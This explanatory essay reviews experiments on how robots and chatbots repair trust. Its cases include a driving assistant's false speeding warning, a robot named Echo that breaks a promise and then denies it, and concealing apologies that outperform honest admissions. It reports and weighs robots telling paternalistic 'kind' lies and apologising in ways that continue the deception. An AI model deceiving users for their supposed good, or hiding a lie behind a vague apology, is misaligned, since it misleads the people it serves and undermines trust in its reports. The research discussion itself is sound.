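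The false warning also changed how people drove. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the research, 45% of the in-person participants, or nine people, did not speed, and a common reason was that the robot seemed to know more than they did. People with the assistant were 3.5 times as likely to keep to the limit as another group of 100 online participants who drove without one.

The lie was paternalistic, since the robot was guessing that the driver couldn't be trusted to drive safely. Only the people who read the apology with a reason learned this. People who read the other admissions knew that the robot had deceived them but not why, and could have imagined a selfish motive or a careless designer. So only one of the five replies tests how people respond to a lie they have been told was well meant.

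The lie also may not have helped the driver. Driving more slowly may prevent a crash, but in the story the friend will die if the journey takes too long. Some participants may have resented the advice as much as the dishonesty, and a kind lie with a clearer benefit might be easier to forgive.

### Why the bare apology did best

Rogers and Webber think that people take a robot's false statement for a malfunction unless someone tells them otherwise. A driver who reads only "I am sorry" can blame a faulty sensor, but one who reads "I am sorry that I deceived you" learns that the robot misled them on purpose, which is worse. Students often also assumed a malfunction when the robot announced false results at rock-paper-scissors.

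If that is right, the bare apology may just avoid the further damage that an admission does, rather than being especially good at repairing trust. But it did better than the reply with no apology, which admitted nothing either, so saying sorry seems to have helped a little. Alternatively, some drivers may have already guessed that the warning was a lie and disliked seeing the word "deceived". Drivers' own accounts of why the warning was false would help separate these explanations.

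The result is awkward because the most effective apology continues the deception. "I am sorry" is not a false statement, but a robot that says it to keep the driver believing that a sensor was faulty is misleading the driver a second time. OpenAI's rule against misleading omissions would probably forbid this, but a company that judged apologies only by users' trust ratings would choose it.

The driver also loses useful information. A driver who blames the sensor might have it repaired and then trust the next police warning completely, while one who learns about the lie might tell the assistant never to lie again, or switch it off.

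Concealment can also damage trust further if it fails. *I Don't Believe You*, by Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, summarises research on people which found that someone who denied a breach of integrity and was later exposed was trusted less than if they had apologised. A bare apology is vaguer than a denial, so exposure might do less damage. Rogers and colleagues' experiment ended before drivers who had read the bare apology could learn the truth, so it can't show whether the bare apology's advantage would have lasted.

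### Lies and other breaches between people

Knowledge at Wharton illustrates why the type of breach matters. If a friend borrows your rented film and forgets to return it, you might lend him another. But if he tells you he returned it and you then see it on top of his television, an apology and a promise may not be enough.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this difference with 262 people, almost all of them aged 19 to 22. In each round of a game, the participant had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was invented and behaved the same way towards everyone, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

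Half the participants also received false messages before the first two rounds, promising to return $12, so the researchers could compare people whose partner had only been greedy with those whose partner had also lied. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or nothing.

The table shows the percentage of people who would pass the money in the long run, according to the researchers' statistical model. The percentages are calculated from the published earnings. A pair earns $6 in total if the participant keeps the money and $18 if the participant passes it, so average earnings of $12.28 mean that (12.28 − 6)/12, or 52%, pass it. The last two columns give trust in the partner at the end of the game, on a seven-point scale.

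| Message before the third round | Would pass money: not lied to | Would pass money: lied to | Final trust: not lied to | Final trust: lied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Apology | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology and promise | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

Without any message, the lies lowered long-run trust by 37 percentage points, although the partner had behaved just as badly towards both groups. The apology had no significant effect on either group. The promise raised the share who passed money in the third round by 58 points among people who hadn't been lied to, but only about 7 points among those who had. The 73% in the last row is tentative, because those groups had only about 30 people each and the long-run differences between messages could be due to chance.

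Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong claim, since the experiment had seven rounds and the long-run figures are projections. The partner in the experiment won back much of the trust by behaving well, even from people who had been lied to.

Three features of the experiment make it an uncertain guide to well-meant lies. The lies were selfish, since the partner kept all $18. The apology was for taking too much money and didn't mention the false messages. The lies were also promises, and people who had seen two promises broken had an obvious reason to ignore another. They might not have had such a reason if the lies had been compliments.

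### When a robot breaks a promise or cheats

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people, mostly students, play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot named Echo. Both players earned points by shooting asteroids. Now and then, one of them could choose between earning a bonus for every asteroid on the screen and freezing the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but then froze it anyway.

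Echo immediately either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which presented the breach as one of competence, or celebrated, which presented it as one of integrity. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, the participant could freeze Echo in return, although this usually earned fewer points than the asteroid bonus.

Of the participants whose robot celebrated and then denied everything, 60% retaliated. The figure was 30% when it celebrated and then apologised, 29% when it claimed a mistake and then denied pushing the button, and 14% when it claimed a mistake and apologised. The difference between 60% and 30% just missed statistical significance. By the sixth round, when participants next had the opportunity to retaliate, how Echo had presented the breach no longer made a significant difference.

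Trust ratings after the game were highest, at 3.54 out of 7, when the robot, Echo, claimed to have made a mistake and apologised. Trust was lower (2.88) when Echo apologised after plainly acting on purpose. As in the driving experiment, people forgave a robot more easily when they could believe it had malfunctioned.

Echo came closest to an honest confession in this experiment when it apologised after celebrating. It said that it had promised not to freeze the participant, had done it anyway and wouldn't do it again. This made participants surer that it had lied to them, with an average agreement of 6.50 out of 7, compared with 5.05 when it celebrated and denied it. But they also seemed less inclined to retaliate, so a confession may reduce anger even when it confirms the offence.

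Both of Echo's apologies also included a promise that it wouldn't happen again. In the money game, the promise restored trust but the apology did not, so the promise may explain part of the effect of Echo's apologies.

Research on people suggests that denial can work better than apology after a breach of integrity. In an earlier experiment, participants saw a job applicant accused of filing a false tax return. They trusted the applicant more after an apology if the fault came from ignorance of the rules, but more after a denial if it was deliberate. Sebo and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in trust ratings for robots. However, participants did not trust the robot that denied a deliberate act significantly more than the one that apologised for it, and they retaliated most against the one that denied it. The denial was also hard to believe because participants had just heard the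 robot celebrate.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study at Utrecht University, added compensation to the comparison. People played collaborative games with a Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated, according to Melot Chesnel's 2024 master's thesis on the same study. The robot then apologised, denied it or offered compensation. Cheating did more harm to moral trust, while bad play did more harm to trust in the robot's performance. In both cases, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did.

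The best reply also depended on the person. People who already trusted robots a great deal were far more willing to work with the robot again after an apology. This may help explain why studies of trust repair disagree so often. Similarly, the 20 people in Sebo's experiment who felt they had promised Echo not to freeze it rated it as more trustworthy than the others did. Of these 20, 90% never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise.

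Utrecht's later online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), tested apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot repeatedly let people down. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort.

It is hard to say what would compensate someone for a white lie, but the obvious candidate is the truth it replaced. An assistant that had praised a weak poem could offer a frank and careful critique, which would help a writer who wanted to improve but not one who wanted comfort. None of these experiments tested this, and breaking a promise or cheating in a game is not the same as telling a kind lie.

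### Explaining that the harm was deliberate

Admitting to a well-meant lie amounts to saying, "I did it on purpose, but for a good reason." Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation of this kind, though not for a lie, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In their study, 44 students, most of them Dutch, carried out two simulated military missions with a partner who was supposed to guide them around explosives. Half of the students had a robot as their partner, and the rest had a human soldier.

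In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of the participant. In one, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, though it knew this had exposed the participant to danger. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it and after the explanation.

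| Quality | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner's ratings for benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely when it blamed an error. When it explained its choice instead, its integrity rating hardly changed and its benevolence rating fell further. The results were similar for robot and human partners, but with 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

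Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing without another explosion. That would not explain the difference between the two missions, but the wording of the explanations may have contributed to it. The partner that blamed its sensor also said it had failed to advise the participant correctly, which sounds like an apology, while the other partner only defended its decision.

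These results support Rogers and Webber's suspicion that robots benefit when people think they have malfunctioned. They are less discouraging for kind lies than they seem. The partner justified the risk by citing the mission, not the participant's own good, so it is unsurprising that people thought it cared less about them. A robot that lied to spare someone's feelings could give a reason that concerned that person. The person might not believe it, though, since people resented human liars who had guessed at their interests, even when the liar explained that the lie was meant to help.

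### When apologies wear out

A robot that tells kind lies will probably tell more than one, so it matters whether an apology still works the next time. The main evidence comes from Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's simulated warehouse experiments, which concern errors rather than lies. A robot picks boxes for loading onto a truck, and the participant checks that each is correct. The robot sometimes picks the wrong box, then apologises, denies the mistake, explains it or promises to do better.

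In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the end, none of these replies had fully repaired its trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an overview of this research, reports that the robot's perceived ability and integrity never fully recovered. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well over repeated mistakes, and denials were consistently the worst.

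In another of the experiments described in the same overview, the replies significantly affected trust only after the second mistake. So not all the results fit a pattern in which each apology works a little less well than the last. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the mistakes may have followed each other too quickly for trust to recover. If a household robot told one white lie a month, people would have more time to forgive it, but also to wonder what else was untrue.

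Other studies of errors also find that people lose patience with a robot that keeps failing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks, and 90% were willing to try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The robot's apologies improved people's opinion of its communication more than their belief in its competence. *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a study of 54 people, found that earlier failures continued to affect trust and that people gave higher ratings to robots that showed some awareness of having failed.

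Even after a robot's errors, attempts to repair trust help little on average. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, describes Esterwood and Robert's analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all of which included a group whose robot didn't try to repair trust. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to matter in practice. Individual studies can look more encouraging. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, people guided a robot through a maze, and justifications, promises and even denials all repaired trust after its mistakes.

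Lies may not follow the same course as errors. A robot that keeps picking the wrong box may be bad at its job, and a software update could fix it. Repeated lies are more likely to look like a policy, so an apology for the third lie might seem less sincere than one for a third wrong box. But someone who accepts the reason for one well-meant lie may accept it for the next. Researchers still concentrate on errors. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026), for instance, describes a planned experiment to test whether jokes help a robot recover from mistakes in sorting boxes.

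### How people want chatbots to apologise

Research on chatbot apologies also concerns errors rather than lies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user named Alice noticed. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, invented an academic article, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, all followed by the same correction. In a rote apology the chatbot just said sorry, in an empathic one it addressed the harm and expressed regret, and in an explanatory one it described how the mistake happened.

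People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but when the chatbot had given biased career advice they preferred the empathetic one, and when it had invented an article they had no clear preference. Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, not how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards. They left out flattery, the chatbot behaviour closest to a white lie, because they wanted mistakes that users could plausibly detect and the chatbot could correct.

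People may like explanations in general and still think less of a robot when the explanation is that it deceived them. This could explain why people preferred explanations from the chatbot, while a rote "I am sorry" did best in the driving experiment. The chatbot explained how a mistake had happened, but the driving assistant's explanation revealed that there had been no mistake. When the assistant had already admitted deceiving drivers, adding an explanation did help.

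Ashktorab and colleagues also describe the philosopher Nick Smith's account of an ideal apology, in which the offender sets out the facts, accepts responsibility, no longer endorses the decision and commits to reform. A well-meant lie is hard to apologise for in this way. The bare "I am sorry" doesn't set out the facts, because it doesn't mention the lie. The driving assistant's fuller apology gives the facts but also defends the lie as the best way to slow the driver down, which makes it closer to a justification than an apology.

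### Which repair suits a well-meant lie

An admission is the only honest starting point, but when Rogers and colleagues tested it directly, it did worse at repairing trust than a bare apology that hid the lie. That comparison is a poor one, because people who trusted the robot because they mistakenly believed a sensor was faulty could lose that trust when they found out. A fairer test would compare the two after everyone had learned the truth. If the bare apology then did worse, there would be a practical as well as a moral case for admitting the lie early.

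Some evidence supports giving the kind reason for the lie. This was the best of the three admissions in the driving experiment, though it didn't fully restore trust, and the reason given, that the driver seemed unstable, could easily offend. A reason based on a wish the person had expressed, such as a request for encouragement, might work better, because people judged human liars less harshly when the liar knew what they wanted. Nobody appears to have tested such a reason with a robot. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review also noted that research on robots had not explicitly examined breaches of benevolence, so there is little evidence on whether a robot that seems not to care can persuade people that it does.

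The reason an assistant gives for a lie also has to be true. If it said a self-serving lie was meant kindly, users who noticed would learn to distrust its explanations as well as its original statements.

A promise to stop lying is in some ways the best response to a lie, because it addresses whether the person can believe the robot in future. In the money game, promises helped most when there had been no deception, and did little at first when there had. No experiment covered here tested a robot's promise to stop telling well-meant lies separately from an apology. Such a promise might work better than promises did in the game, since a robot that has told a kind lie hasn't necessarily broken a promise before.

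A robot that still regards the lie as right can't honestly promise not to repeat it. It could promise only to be truthful about serious matters such as drug doses, or to ask beforehand whether the person wants comfort or the facts. People would then need to see it keep that promise. In the money game, participants saw after every round whether the partner had returned the $9, but someone who shows an assistant a poem can't check in this way whether its next compliment is sincere.
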